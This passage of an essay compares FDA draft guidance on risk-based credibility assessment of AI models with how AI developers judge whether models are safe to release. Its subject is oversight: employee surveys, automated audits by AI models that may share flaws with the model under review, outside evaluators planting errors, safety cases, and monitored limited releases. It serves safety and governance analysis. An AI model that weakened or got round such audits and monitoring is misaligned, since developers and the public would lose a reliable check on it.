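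In the other example, an AI system examines images of vials to check that each contains the right volume of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the company also measures the volume directly in a sample from every batch. This makes the influence of the AI system low and the overall risk medium.

A higher risk calls for stricter performance criteria and more detailed documentation. The FDA wants companies to test a model on data not used to develop it, and to give a confidence interval with every performance estimate. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together. The draft sets no numerical pass mark, but the FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with it early. Early discussion makes it harder to lower the standard after seeing the results.

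When the evidence falls short, the company can add other kinds of evidence so that less depends on the model, test the model more rigorously or develop it with more data, introduce controls that reduce the risk, or change the modelling approach. If none of these is enough, it has to revise or give up the proposed use.

The scheme fits the decision rule fairly well. Decision consequence corresponds to the loss from wrongly acting, and model influence is roughly the share of the odds that comes from AI evidence. The loss from wrongly waiting is harder to see in the scheme, because both examples cover only the harm from trusting a wrong model.

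A developer could rate uses of automated safety research in the same way. Using an agent's result to choose the next experiment would be low on both scales. Releasing a model mainly because an automated audit found nothing wrong would be high on both. Moving from high risk to medium is difficult because a safety researcher can't directly measure whether a model would cause a disaster, whereas the drug company can open a vial and measure what is inside. More evidence reduces the AI's influence only if it comes from a different source. If agents from one model family ran the audit, wrote the supporting papers and summarised them, the AI's influence is still high, however much evidence there is.

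The FDA marks its draft "Not for implementation", and the US health department still listed it as a draft in July 2026. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that month that the departures of the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and its chief AI officer had raised doubts about its AI plans. Tala Fakhouri, a contact for the original draft, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who now led the agency-wide work. In November the FDA (2026) called a regulatory framework for AI a key priority.

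Related draft guidance from the FDA, published in March 2026, takes the same approach to alternatives to animal testing, including computer models, according to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026). The FDA considers what decision a method will support and whether the method is good enough for that purpose. A method without formal validation can still count as part of a larger body of evidence. The FDA also warns that its use of a method in one review is not general approval. The equivalent warning for AI safety would be that an audit good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next.

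The FDA has also acted against a company that relied on AI with too little checking. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026) describes an April 2026 warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used an AI tool to write product specifications, manufacturing procedures and control records. When inspectors found gaps in how the company had validated its processes, its representatives reportedly said they had not known about the requirements because the tool's output had not included them. They treated the lack of a warning as evidence that nothing was missing, and the main danger in accepting an automated safety assessment is making the same mistake.

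### What AI developers do

AI developers judge their models on several kinds of evidence, which differ in who does the checking and how clearly anyone has defined what counts as enough.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a survey of employees about their use of the model. Bowkis and colleagues cite it as an example of how people may form an overall safety assessment implicitly, by asking researchers what they think. The employees in effect both supply the evidence and judge it. They are well placed to notice faults that appear in daily work, but many of them use the model for similar tasks and discuss it with one another, so agreement among twenty employees is much weaker evidence than twenty independent checks.

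AI models do a growing share of the analysis, for example in automated audits and in Anthropic's index of how much of its research Claude leads. These checks cover far more material than people could read, but the AI doing the checking may share flaws with the model under review. Before relying on such an audit to release a model, a developer would need to state an acceptable rate of misbehaviour and how many planted faults the audit must catch, because a falling average rating doesn't establish either threshold.

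Outside evaluators provide more independence. METR used a capability threshold to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research. Such a threshold does not specify how sure an evaluator must be that a model falls below it. This mattered because METR did not consider its own time-horizon estimates robust.

Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators about the same access as its employees would go further. Evaluators inside a company could see the choices that worry Douglas, such as which experiments researchers abandoned and which transcripts they left out. They could also plant errors to test the company's checks. Since they don't lose revenue when a release is late, their view of the loss ratio may be closer to the public's. How much difference this makes depends on whether they can delay a decision or only comment on it.

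In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before training runs continue. A developer would then have to stop unless somebody could show that continuing was safe enough, whereas now it normally continues unless somebody finds a reason to stop. This would be valuable when the main evidence of safety is that nobody has found a problem. But a safety case can be long, well organised and still too weak, so the requirement would need a standard of proof and a reviewer with the power to reject the case. Even Bowkis and colleagues, who define an overall safety assessment as a probability, say only that developers would deploy the next agent if the assessment were "good enough".

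Setting the required level of confidence in advance would expose a common mistake, in which a developer gathers the evidence it can get and then decides that this was enough. It would not make the estimate more accurate. Instead of gathering more of the same evidence, a developer that can't reach the required level can reduce the harm an error would do, for example by releasing the model to a few users under close monitoring and keeping the ability to withdraw it. If this reduces the loss ratio from 9,999 to 99, the developer needs 99 per cent confidence instead of 99.99. The lower standard applies only to the limited release, and only if the monitoring would catch the harm in time.
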